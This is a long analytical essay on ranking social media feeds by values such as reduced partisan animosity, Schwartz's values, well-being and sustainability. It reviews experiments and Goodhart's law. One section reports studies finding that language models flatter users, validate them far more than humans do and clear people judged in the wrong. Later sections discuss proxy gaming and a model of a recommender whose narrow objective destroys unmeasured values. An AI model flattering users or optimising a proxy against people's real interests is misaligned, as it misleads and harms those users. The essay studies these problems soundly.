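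Both day-after intervals come very close to zero. The two results are more convincing together, because different participants moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Treating them as two measurements of one effect gives an average of about 2.3 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 3.8.

The true effect may still be a little smaller than that. Using a pilot with 70 people, the researchers had planned for a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 and 2.5 points in the two experiments. The day-after ratings were noisier than expected, and intervals this wide imply that the chance was only a little over 50%. When the chance is that low, experiments that do detect an effect tend to overestimate it.

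Surprisingly, adding 23% more AAPA posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. This may be because the extension picked each added post from the 100 highest-scoring ones available, so the added posts were probably much more hostile than the average post that the other experiment pushed down. The intervals are also wide enough that the similarity could be due to chance.

Participants probably didn't guess what the researchers wanted. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, they knew their feeds would change but not in which direction. About three-quarters said afterwards they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

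When AAPA fell, the in-feed surveys showed a larger change in warmth than the day-after survey, but when it rose, the changes were almost the same. The in-feed surveys measured a more immediate response. In the experiment that reduced AAPA, the control group saw an AAPA post just before the survey, while the treatment group did not see that post. Part of the larger change in the in-feed surveys may be a reaction that lasted only a few minutes.

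The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the day-after survey, and the researchers conclude that they were probably short-lived. That may be right, but the survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media *during the previous week*, so a week with noticeably less anger should have affected the answers. Perhaps people don't remember such moments well, or a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time" is too coarse to show the change.

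The researchers found no detectable difference in the effect between the parties, but with only 425 Republicans spread over four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real one. Northeastern Global News went further, reporting a two-point change regardless of party.

These results are about warmth and emotion. The data files for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* show that the researchers also asked participants about the other seven attitudes, including support for violence and undemocratic practices, before and after the ten days. Neither the article's abstract nor its summary mentions an effect on any of them. The answers are public, so other researchers can test whether a feed with fewer anti-democratic posts made people less anti-democratic, as the objective's name implies.

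### Three years in a week

Piccardi and colleagues compare the two changes in warmth to about three years of change in American affective polarisation. The comparison assumes that warmth towards the other party has been falling by about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the interval around the 2.11-point effect corresponds to a little under three months to almost six years of change.

The comparison is useful because it shows that the national average takes years to move two points out of 100, a change that might otherwise sound negligible. But the national trend is a lasting change across a population, whereas the experiment measured a difference between two groups on the day after a week of treatment. One person's answer might well vary by more than two points between a good morning and a bad one. The comparison gives no reason to think that a second week of treatment would undo another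 three years of the trend, or that the first week's effect would last a month.

The results from PolitiFeed and the megastudy are a better comparison. Downranking on PolitiFeed and the average treatment in the megastudy each made a difference of about five points. The effect on X was less than half as large. Effects often shrink when researchers move from a controlled setting to ordinary life, where everything else people read that week can also influence them. The method deserves credit for still having an effect under those conditions.

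### The cost in engagement

The published article and its preprint seem to differ on engagement. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on the number of sessions, time spent, replies, likes or reposts. Participants shown less AAPA content liked 4.15% of the posts they viewed and averaged 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 4.96% and 1.53 in the control group.

Accounts of the published version describe a small drop in usage. ScienceBlog reported that participants whose feeds contained less AAPA spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, although they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder also reported less time and fewer likes. The later analysis deserves more weight, so a platform should expect to lose a little usage. Jia and colleagues' statement that their feeds did not compromise engagement probably holds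 only for a mock site.

The preprint gives some reason to doubt ScienceBlog's explanation that anger and contempt keep people scrolling. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but AAPA posts attracted no more than milder political ones. If that is generally true, a platform could limit the loss of engagement by replacing hostile political posts with civil political posts rather than non-political ones. The experiment didn't test this, because it only moved hostile posts down, and whatever X had ranked next took their place.

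### Why other feed experiments found no effect

The largest tests of feeds and polarisation before the X experiment found no detectable effect on affective polarisation. In these tests, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranking on Facebook and Instagram with reverse-chronological order for some users. In separate experiments on Facebook, they showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts.

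Jia and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the contrast with their own results. The first is that PolitiFeed contained only political posts, whereas one estimate they cite puts politics at about 2% of posts on Facebook. Even a large change to a Facebook feed may therefore alter little of what people read about politics. Timing may also matter, since Jia and colleagues asked about feelings within minutes, and a passing reaction is easier to shift than an attitude held for years.

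Another possibility is that the interventions differ in how directly they target hostility. The AAPA score selects hostile posts, while changing how much users see from like-minded sources, or switching them to a chronological feed, alters their exposure to hostility only indirectly. A post from a like-minded source may be civil, and a chronological feed contains whatever the accounts a user follows have posted, hostile or not. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar argument about two earlier field experiments that showed people more content from the other side. One reduced polarisation and the other increased it, as might happen if the tone of the posts mattered more than which side they came from.

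A seven-week experiment on X, the platform that Piccardi and colleagues used, helps to separate these explanations by comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological one. According to Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026), the algorithmic feed contained more political posts, more posts from activists and fewer from news organisations. Participants' exposure to politics changed a good deal, but their affective polarisation did not change significantly. A low dose can't easily explain that result. Targeting can, but so can time, if people react to a new feed in the first week and are used to it by the seventh.

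In PolitiFeed, date order did as well as reranking by the score. On real platforms, however, date order has had no detectable effect on polarisation, while reranking by the score has had a small one. This is the best reason so far to think that the construct adds something, although the experiments being compared differed in participants, length and year. A direct test would give some X users a chronological feed and others an AAPA-reranked feed for the same few months.

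The result of such a test might depend on its timing, because its baseline, the engagement ranking, keeps changing. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who said that the ranking no longer favours replies as it once did. He said a recent change, which gave extra weight to predicted replies when the post came from a friend, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X now has fewer hostile posts for a reranking to move, and the effect found in 2024 may overstate what the same reranking would achieve today. Beckwith quotes Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker's commentary on the experiment, in which they warn that findings about one platform may not apply to another, or to the same platform four years later.

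### Beyond a single week

Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasts. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a University of Toronto psychologist who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American that the effects might fade or build up over time (*Algorithms really do create political polarization*). Piccardi and colleagues argue that a platform would apply the ranking continuously, so an effect that wore off when the treatment stopped would matter less. But the effect could also wear off during the treatment if people got used to a calmer feed or found hostile posts on another site.

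The effect on behaviour is almost as uncertain. The extension recorded likes, reposts and replies, but a count of replies doesn't show whether they were kinder. The megastudy's money-sharing results are a reason to expect some change in behaviour, but with an effect of only two points, that change would probably be very small and might not extend to how people vote or what they say at work.

The experiment also changed the feeds of only a few hundred people on X. If X reranked everyone's feed, a user's friends would see fewer hostile posts too, and would have fewer to pass on or complain about. People whose hostile posts lost their audience might soften their tone or learn to evade the classifier. The total effect could be several times the two points found in the experiment, or close to nothing. Randomly assigning individuals can't show which, because each participant still interacts with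 people whose feeds are unchanged. To find out, a platform would have to rerank the feeds of whole groups of connected users, such as everyone in a region, and compare them with similar groups whose feeds it left alone.

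## Does the method carry over to other values?

Premise 5, that the method works for other values, contains three claims that need separate evidence: a language model can label posts for another construct, a platform can rank a feed by those labels, and the ranking strengthens the value in people's lives. Suppose a site wants its users to be more patient. Its model might find every post that praises patience, and the site might show those posts first, but a woman who scrolls past twenty of them may be no more patient with her children that evening.

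Researchers have tested the full method for partisan animosity, and reranked feeds made people slightly warmer towards the other party. For other values, most of the evidence is about labelling and ranking.

### Nineteen values in a circle

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues have made the fullest attempt to extend the method, in their study of value-ranked feeds. They start from Shalom Schwartz's general theory of values. Schwartz defines values as goals that guide a person across many situations and that matter more to some people than to others. Honesty, for example, can matter among friends, colleagues and strangers, whereas a norm usually applies in one setting.

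*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory's history. Schwartz's 1992 version had ten values and drew on a 56-question survey of 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined 2012 version has 19 values, arranged in a circle in four broad groups, and drew on a 57-question survey of 6,059 people in ten countries.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
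|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (public image) | Self-transcendence |
| Openness to change | Self-directed thoughts, self-directed actions, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity, humility | Openness to change |

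Values close together on the circle share a motive, so one action often serves both, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, a man with one free Saturday may value both caring and achievement, but he has to choose between visiting his mother in her care home and studying for a promotion exam.

The circle is useful for ranking because space at the top of a feed is limited, so promoting one value leaves less room for others. A designer can use the theory to predict which values will probably get less room. The eight variables in the democratic attitude model have no structure that would support such a prediction.

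### What the labels capture

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had GPT-4o score each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values at once. The prompt contained a short definition of each value, two example posts that the researchers had scored, and the new post with its images and links. One example post reports that a child carrying a white flag has been killed, and the researchers gave it a 6 for caring. That score makes sense if the post expresses concern for victims, but a user who asks for more caring may expect something gentler.

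To check the labels, they used about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, compared with 1.07 for a single person's ratings against the average of the other raters. The model did at least as well as a single person on 16 of the 19 values.

Beating a single person is easier than it sounds when people disagree. Epstein and colleagues collected the ratings from 1,079 Americans, who rated 5,211 posts from X after passing a short training and a test on what the values mean. Even so, when two people rated the same post on the 19 values, the rank correlation between their ratings averaged only 0.201. The correlation between a person and GPT-4o, given no worked examples, averaged 0.165, so by this measure the model agreed with people less than they agreed with one another.

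The two results can both be right. A model does well on average error if it stays close to the middle of human opinion, while the rank correlation depends on whether it picks out the same values as strongest in a post. Small disagreements can also lower the correlation sharply. If one rater sees only a trace of caring and another sees only a trace of tolerance, their correlation is slightly below zero, although they agree that the other 17 values are absent.

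Some of the disagreement seems to come from people interpreting posts differently rather than from carelessness. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a post saying that not every disability is visible. All the raters thought it strongly expressed concern for equality, and none thought it expressed tradition, but they were divided over humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers. For eight of the values, how strongly a person held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post.

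Epstein and colleagues improved the labels in two steps. They trained GPT-4o further on 600 posts that people had rated fairly consistently, which raised its average correlation with individual raters to 0.294. They then adjusted the predictions for each rater using that person's answers to 25 extra questions, which raised the correlation to 0.334. Raters agreed with their personalized labels more than with one another.

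Personal labels suit a feed that each user designs for herself but work poorly for a societal objective, because the platform then needs one score per post and has to decide whose reading counts. The two researchers who wrote the anti-democratic codebook agreed closely with each other, but this is weak evidence of how well ordinary readers would agree on a value as hard to see in a post as humility.

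### Ranking by two opposed values

Once the posts have labels, the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software adds up the weighted labels, as X does with its engagement predictions, and sorts the posts from highest to lowest. Tied posts keep the order X gave them.

This example uses four invented posts and two opposed values, with the other 17 weights at zero. Ana wants more caring and less achievement, so she sets the weights to 1 and −1. Ben wants both but cares less about achievement, so he sets them to 1 and 0.5.

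| Post | Caring | Achievement | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours cook for a family after a house fire | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A nurse wins an award for running a free clinic | 4 | 5 | −1 | 6.5 |
| A man passes the bar exam at his third attempt | 0 | 6 | −6 | 3 |
| A man says that only fools give to charity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ben sees the nurse first because her post scores on both values. Ana sees the neighbours first, then the man who sneers at charity, then the nurse. If she had reversed the weights, she would have seen the same four posts in the opposite order.

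Ana presumably doesn't want the sneer in second place. It ranks there because posts that oppose caring score 0, the same as posts that have nothing to do with it. *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), a study of Schwartz's values on Reddit, instead instructs raters to count a sentence that violates a value as expressing it, and to record separately whether the sentence supports or violates the value. If the sneer counted as −5 for caring, Ana would see it below the nurse. Two teams can therefore follow the same theory faithfully and build feeds that treat a hostile post in opposite ways.

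The weighted sum also can't express conditions. A user might want posts about caring only when they concern politics, and no set of 19 weights will produce that. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest letting people describe such wishes in ordinary language.

### Whether people recognise the result

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the ranking in their own feeds. In March 2025, 141 X users filled in Schwartz's 57-question survey and installed a browser extension that collected posts from their "For You" timelines. For each of a participant's four strongest values, the researchers made two feeds from about 270 of these posts. One showed the 20 posts that scored highest on the value, and the other showed the first 20 in X's order. The participant saw the two feeds side by side, without labels, and chose the one they thought had more content reflecting the value.

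Participants chose correctly in 76.1% of the 564 trials, where guessing would give 50%. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they recognised the feed in about 52% of trials. Accuracy was 89.7% for caring and 62.0% for self-directed actions, but 47.1% for interpersonal conformity, no better than guessing. The figures for some values are based on very few trials, such as four for dominance.

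In July 2025, another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. The researchers randomly limited each person to between one and five sliders or allowed all 19, then ran four blind comparisons using new posts. Participants who had changed one value recognised their feed 72.6% of the time. Those who had changed more than one did so 61.5% of the time. On the same assumption about guessing, they actually recognised their feed in only about 23% of trials.

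The drop appeared in an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, and recognition did not clearly fall further as people changed more values. The drop is still a problem for the method, since most people care about more than one value. Part of the drop may be due to the task, because comparing two feeds on five values at once is hard even if the ranking is perfect.

The near-zero correlation between value-ranked feeds and X's order comes from the 47 people who could use every slider. The measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of posts that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. The average tau of 0.06 means the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. Tau for individual feeds ranged from −0.57 to 0.67.

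This shows that the sliders changed the feed a great deal, but shuffling the posts at random would also give an average of about zero. The recognition experiments show that the new order had some connection with the chosen values. In a small follow-up, where the alternative was a random shuffle instead of X's engagement-based order, people who could use all 19 sliders recognised their own feed 69.4% of the time, compared with 61.0% in the main experiment. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that X's order may already reflect a little of what users value, although only 37 people took part in that condition.

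Neither experiment tested whether a feed ranked by caring makes people more caring, or even happier with the feed after a month. Each participant used the system in a single session. Testing recognition first is sensible, because a ranking that nobody can recognise may not reflect the value. But people can recognise that a feed is full of caring posts without changing how they behave.

### A library of 78 values

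*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) comes closest so far to the shared repository that Bernstein and colleagues imagined. Its browser extension reranks a user's X feed by whichever values they pick from a list of 78. The list began as 145 values from six sources, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs, Hofstede's dimensions of culture and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities care about.

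The method works only for values that a rater can identify in the content of a single post, so they removed the others from the list. They kept "compassion" but removed "diversity of content," because no post is diverse by itself, and control over one's recommender, because that is a property of the platform. They also removed values that depend too heavily on personal taste, which left 111.

They then merged pairs of values whose labels often occurred together in posts and kept the first of each pair. This makes the list easier to use, but values can occur together on X without being the same. If most posts about courage were also about patriotism, the procedure could merge the two, and a user who wanted stories about brave firefighters would also get patriotic posts.

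GPT-4o-mini labels each post as not reflecting, weakly reflecting or strongly reflecting a value. Kolluri and colleagues checked its labels for 12 of the values, using about 30 posts per value and five human raters per post. The model's labels matched the average human rating on whether a value was present at all 81.2% of the time. Agreement ranged from 68.8% for restraint to 100% for biological and physiological needs.

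An accuracy of 81.2% can hide weak labels when most of the posts contain the value. For "knowledgeable people", the published figures imply that the model was right about 22 of 30 posts. People had judged the value present in 20 of them, so a program that always answered "present" would have been right almost as often. The other values in the library use the same prompt but have no published check of this kind.

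Kolluri and colleagues also tested whole feeds. They gave three language models the user's chosen weights and two feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by value, and asked which followed the weights. These judges picked the value-ranked feed 71.3% of the time on average (61.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.0% for GPT-4o and 77.0% for Gemini 2.5). This is an easy way to check whether the software works, but it is weak evidence about people, because the judges and the labeller are all language models and may misunderstand a value in the same way. For example, if GPT-4o-mini labels boasting as wisdom, GPT-4o may make the same mistake when it judges the feed.

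In the human studies, which were about choice and control, 10 of 12 people interviewed preferred the full library to a single set of values after trying both. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 had the full library and the others had only one of its six sources. Equality received an average weight of 0.50 from people with a single source and 0.07 from those with the full library. Kolluri and colleagues think that users with the full library had moved to more specific values, such as "broadminded" or "care, compassion, empathy". This seems plausible, and it means that a low weight on equality doesn't show that people care little about it, because the weight a value receives depends partly on what else is on the list.

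### Constructs for language models

Researchers can also use the method outside feeds, with a construct guiding how they score a chatbot's replies. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this for flattery. Earlier tests mostly measured whether a model agrees with a user's false statement, such as "I think Nice is the capital of France." Those tests miss flattery in personal advice, where nobody states a fact that researchers can check.

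Cheng and colleagues borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, which is the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. (Schwartz's value of the same name is about protecting one's public image.) Positive face is the wish for approval, and negative face is the wish to be left free from imposition. Social sycophancy, on this account, is preserving the user's face too much. The researchers turned it into five behaviours:

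- comforting the user without any criticism
- telling users that they did nothing wrong
- hedging advice
- suggesting only ways of coping
- accepting a doubtful premise in the question

GPT-4o scored the replies, and three annotators who knew the project checked 150 replies for each behaviour. GPT-4o's scores matched the annotators' majority verdict at least 83% of the time.

Eight language models answered 3,027 requests for advice that people had also answered. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for humans, and accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for humans. The models also responded to posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. On average, they cleared 42% of the people the forum had judged to be in the wrong. For example, one poster had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park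 without bins, and GPT-4o praised his intention to clean up.

The word "too" makes the definition hard to measure. Comforting someone is often the right thing to do, so counting comforting replies alone doesn't measure excess. Cheng and colleagues use the human answers as a baseline but make clear that they don't treat those answers as correct. Strangers giving advice online can be curt, and a model that offered comfort as rarely as those strangers do might be worse for a user in real distress.

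The test has also changed quickly. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of romantic advice, describes a later version with four dimensions instead of five. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), the moral dimension now covers affirming the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is. This is arguably a better measure because it doesn't depend on a forum's verdict, but scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Models can also rank differently on different tests of sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in Cheng and colleagues' study and the most sycophantic in an earlier one that used factual questions.

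These studies measure what models write. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattering advice can reinforce harmful beliefs, but their study didn't follow anyone who took the advice.

In *ValueNet* (2022), Qiu, Zhao and colleagues collected people's attitudes to more than 20,000 short scenarios, sorted by Schwartz's original ten values, and trained a model to predict those attitudes. They then used its predictions as a reward while training a chatbot to hold conversations in character, and judged the chatbot by standard scores on a collection of such conversations. These scores measure how well the chatbot performed a language task, not whether talking to it made people kinder. That distinction is easy to forget when a paper describes a model as aligned with human values.

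Schwartz's values may be more immediately useful for finding side effects. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha had language models rewrite constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Human raters found that the rewrites put less emphasis on conservation values and more on prosocial ones, such as benevolence. A company could run the same check on a writing assistant to see whether it changes what its users appear to believe.

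### Well-being

Well-being looks like a good candidate for the method, because psychologists have measured it for decades and many people would accept it as a goal. But the questionnaires they use measure how a person's life is going, and a single post or reply often contains very little evidence of that.

Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) argue in *Alignment Plausibility* that a chatbot used for mental health support may, over weeks or months, make a user more dependent, help her avoid what she fears or strengthen a distorted belief, even though no single reply is dangerous. For instance, a man who worries about his heart might ask a chatbot every night whether his pulse is normal and get a kind, accurate answer each time. A rater would score each reply highly, but after three months the man could be unable to sleep without asking.

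Scoring each reply separately can't detect this, however good the codebook is, because the harm lies in the repetition. Williams and colleagues propose borrowing from clinical practice, where a supervisor follows a therapist's work over time. Developers would monitor how conversations develop across sessions and write down values such as preferring long-term well-being to immediate reassurance. Williams and colleagues are arguing for what developers should do, and they offer no evidence yet that users would be better off.

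The effect of a post also depends on who reads it. A runner's account of her first marathon may encourage one reader to take up running and make another, recovering from an eating disorder, feel much worse. Kolluri and colleagues illustrate their extension with an imaginary user who lowers the setting for achievement because she finds other people's successes overwhelming. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' interviews, a man raised the setting for the same value to see more posts about AI. A single well-being score for each post would have to average over such different readers.

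A platform can still use the scale in its original form, by asking people about their lives. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues used this kind of survey in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks, compared their answers with those of users who stayed, and found a small improvement in well-being among those who left. Survey answers are too scarce to rank individual posts, but a few thousand are enough to compare two versions of a feed, so for well-being, the questionnaire may be more useful for evaluating a ranking than for producing one.

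### Environmental sustainability

The method's easier steps are especially easy for sustainability. The closest of Schwartz's values is preservation of nature, and people largely agree on which posts express it. In Epstein and colleagues' data, individual raters differed from the others by an average of 0.74 points on this value, compared with 1.62 for caring, though part of that gap may be because fewer posts mention nature. In Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' first experiment, participants recognised the nature-ranked feed in nine of ten trials.

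Sustainability is a condition of forests, rivers and the atmosphere, which questionnaires about attitudes don't measure. A traveller's rainforest photographs might score 6 for preservation of nature and persuade a thousand readers to fly there. A plumber's post about how a heat pump cut his heating bill might score 0 because it mentions only money, yet do more to reduce emissions. Ranking posts by their score for this value would put the photographs first.

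A better codebook could ask raters how far a post would lead readers to pollute less. Jia and colleagues asked their raters for the same kind of forecast, but this one would be harder because whether a reader buys a heat pump, for example, depends on her income, her landlord and the price of electricity. Even if the post persuades her, the effect on the climate is too small to measure, and only the total across millions of people matters. A platform could test its feed by comparing energy use between regions, but only a large effect would be distinguishable from differences caused by the weather.

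How people discuss a subject can also make a construct a poor fit for a feed. One participant in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' interviews valued nature but lowered its weight for Twitter, because she expected users there to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. A system that set her weights from her survey answers would have got her preference wrong.

### The same scale in another country

A global platform would also need its constructs to keep their meaning across cultures. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance. The usual test treats each survey answer as the result of a simple equation:

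answer = a + b × (strength of the value) + error

Here a is the answer that someone who doesn't hold the value at all would tend to give, and b is how much the answer rises as the value gets stronger. A scale has configural invariance if the same questions measure the same values in every country. It has metric invariance if b is also the same everywhere, which lets researchers compare how the value relates to other things, such as age or voting. Comparing countries' averages requires scalar invariance, which means that a is the same everywhere too.

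Suppose tradition has a strength of 3 for the typical person in each of two countries, and b is 1 in both. People in the first country are more reluctant to disagree with anything, so a is 1 there and 0 in the second. The averages will be 4 and 3, and a researcher who compares them without accounting for a will wrongly conclude that the first country is more traditional.

Schwartz's values have done better than most constructs here, but not perfectly. In *Bringing Values Back In* (2008), Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz examined a short version of Schwartz's survey in 20 European countries. The questions had configural and metric invariance, but scalar invariance held only for some groups of countries. Researchers could therefore study what correlates with valuing tradition across all 20 countries, but could not safely rank all 20 by how traditional they are.

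The effect on a feed depends on how it uses the score. If every post a person sees is in Danish, and the model rates all Danish posts one point too high, their order doesn't change. If the person reads both Danish and Turkish, the error will move the Danish posts up for no good reason. It also affects a fixed cut-off, such as the four-variable rule in the X experiment, which would then catch more posts in one language than in another.

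Even if the survey is invariant, the model's labels may not be. A model might apply a well-translated definition of humility differently to Japanese and American posts, since modesty takes different forms in the two languages. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues warn that language models tend to reflect Western values, and that this bias is hard to detect when people disagree about the right label. Both of their experiments took place in the United States, as did the rating of the posts in Epstein and colleagues' study. A platform could test the labels by having people in several countries rate posts in their own languages, then checking whether the model's errors differ between these groups.

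The questions about "the other party" don't fit a country like the Netherlands, where more than a dozen parties may sit in parliament. Researchers would have to rewrite them before testing them for invariance.

### Steps completed for each value

The table compares how far research on each value has progressed. The last column covers effects on people's attitudes, behaviour or circumstances, and excludes whether they liked or recognised a feed.

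| Value | Labels checked against people | Ranking or scoring tested | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less partisan animosity | Yes, with close agreement | Yes, on a mock site and on X | Warmer feelings, by about five points on the mock site and two on X |
| Less support for undemocratic practices | Yes, with poor agreement | Only as part of a combined score | No significant change on the mock site |
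| Schwartz's 19 values | Yes, though people often disagree with one another | Yes, and people recognised most single-value feeds | Not tested by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues |
| The library of 78 values | For 12 of them | Yes, on users' own X feeds | Not tested by Kolluri and colleagues |
| Less social sycophancy | Yes, with fairly close agreement | Replies from eight models scored | Not tested by Cheng and colleagues |
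| Well-being | Only for related values, such as self-respect | Only through those related values | Measured when people left Facebook, but not for a feed ranked by well-being |
| Environmental sustainability | Only for preservation of nature | Only for preservation of nature, recognised in nine of ten trials | Not tested by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues |

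## What happens when the measure becomes the target

Premise 6 is that the score still tracks the construct after a platform starts optimising the score. The experiments on PolitiFeed and X couldn't test this. The posts on PolitiFeed came from Facebook pages whose owners knew nothing about the score. On X, the researchers reranked too few feeds for any author to notice a smaller audience. If X applied the score to everyone, authors would gain or lose readers because of it every day, and some would change how they write.

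### Two laws from the 1970s

The well-known saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target is a later paraphrase of the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about central banks. *goodharts law* (2018), a blog post that seems to reproduce his own account, describes how predictive relationships in the economy weakened in the early 1970s and broke down most severely for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He meant it as a throwaway line in a paper that he later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984).

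The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim at about the same time. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). He added that the indicator will distort the social process it is supposed to monitor. For example, when a school drills its pupils for an exam, the results become less informative, and the pupils may also learn less.

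Goodhart's law implies that a feed's total anti-democratic score may stop tracking hostility. Campbell's law implies that political discussion itself may get worse, for instance if people learn to make their accusations in coded language and their opponents can no longer answer them.

### Four ways to lose the link

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people often group together under Goodhart's name. All four could affect the democratic attitude model.

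Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error. When a feed picks the posts with the highest totals, it picks hostile posts but also posts the model happened to overrate. Posts with a total of 24 are therefore probably less harmful, on average, than their totals suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases fails in unusual ones. Almost none of the posts that Jia and colleagues used to test GPT-4 supported an undemocratic practice. Among such posts, angry language may be a fairly good sign of harm. In the week after a disputed election, the most harmful posts might be calm legal arguments for setting the result aside, and a rule about angry language would miss them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, compares the difference between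 these two mechanisms to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A team can estimate its ordinary error from the posts it already has, but it can't use them to learn how the score behaves on posts unlike them.

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody changes the measure without changing what it stands for, like a teacher who alters the marks. A platform might offer a tool that softens posts before users publish them, turning "the crooks on the county board" into "the board members whose conduct troubles me". The total would fall. But if readers turned against Republicans because of the closed polling stations rather than the word "crooks", their feelings would stay the same.

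In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure for their own aims. The remove-and-replace feed replaces the posts it removes with pro-democratic ones, so a marketing firm could write hundreds of empty posts praising cooperation between the parties, each with a link to its shop. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such responses to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

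A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another. More accurate ratings, for example, would reduce regressional error but would not discourage the marketing firm.

### What a high score predicts

A short calculation shows the size of the regressional effect. Let U be the proxy, here the model's total for a post, and V the value of interest, here the harm the post does. Suppose that both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they are jointly normal, the two-variable version of a bell curve. If their correlation is r, then

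E(V | U = u) = ru

The left side is the average harm of posts whose proxy score is u. GPT-4's totals correlated at about .75 with the researchers' totals. If the researchers' totals measured harm perfectly, posts two standard deviations above average on the proxy would average 1.5 standard deviations above average in harm. The remaining half a standard deviation is error in the proxy, because selecting posts with high scores also selects posts whose scores are too high.

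But the .75 correlation is only between machine and human ratings, and a platform needs to know how posts affect readers. Nobody has measured how well the researchers' totals track those effects, so suppose, purely for illustration, that the correlation is .3. If the machine's errors are unrelated to the effects, the two correlations multiply to .225, and posts two standard deviations above average on the proxy would average only 0.45 standard deviations above the mean in actual harm. Of two posts picked at random, the one with the higher proxy score would do more harm about 57% of the time. A score that weak could still reduce the average harm in a feed with thousands of posts, but it would be a poor basis for judging any one author.

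Without the assumption about GPT-4's errors, correlations of .75 and .3 mean that the correlation between GPT-4's totals and real harm could be anywhere from about −.41 to .86. It would be high if GPT-4 noticed harmful features that the researchers missed, and negative if its mistakes consistently favoured harmful posts, for instance by giving low totals to calmly worded extremist posts. Only a study of readers' reactions to individual posts could narrow the range.

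In this calculation, a higher proxy score always predicts more harm, so optimising the proxy gives smaller gains than the proxy indicates but never makes things worse. This result depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a proxy as the goal plus an error and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. When very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the correlation between proxy and goal becomes negative among the top scores.

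Suppose that out of 1,000 posts, ten are very harmful and score 20. Another 20 are satire that the model takes literally and scores 24, and the remaining 970 are harmless and score below 12. The score separates the harmful posts from most of the harmless ones, but among the 30 highest-scoring posts, those with the higher score are less harmful.

The real totals aren't normally distributed either, because most posts score close to the minimum of 8, so the formula illustrates the effect but doesn't estimate its size. The fixed range is an advantage because no single misreading can push a total above 24, whereas the reward scores that developers use to train chatbots often have no such limit.

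### An objective that leaves something out

Even an error-free score can do damage if the objective omits something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better, but limited resources force trade-offs. Designers give a system an objective that covers only some of these attributes, and the system improves that objective for as long as it can.

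Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. They leave out diversity, which is about as hard to measure as engagement quality, and well-being, which is much harder. The table follows one possible path from an invented starting point.

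| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

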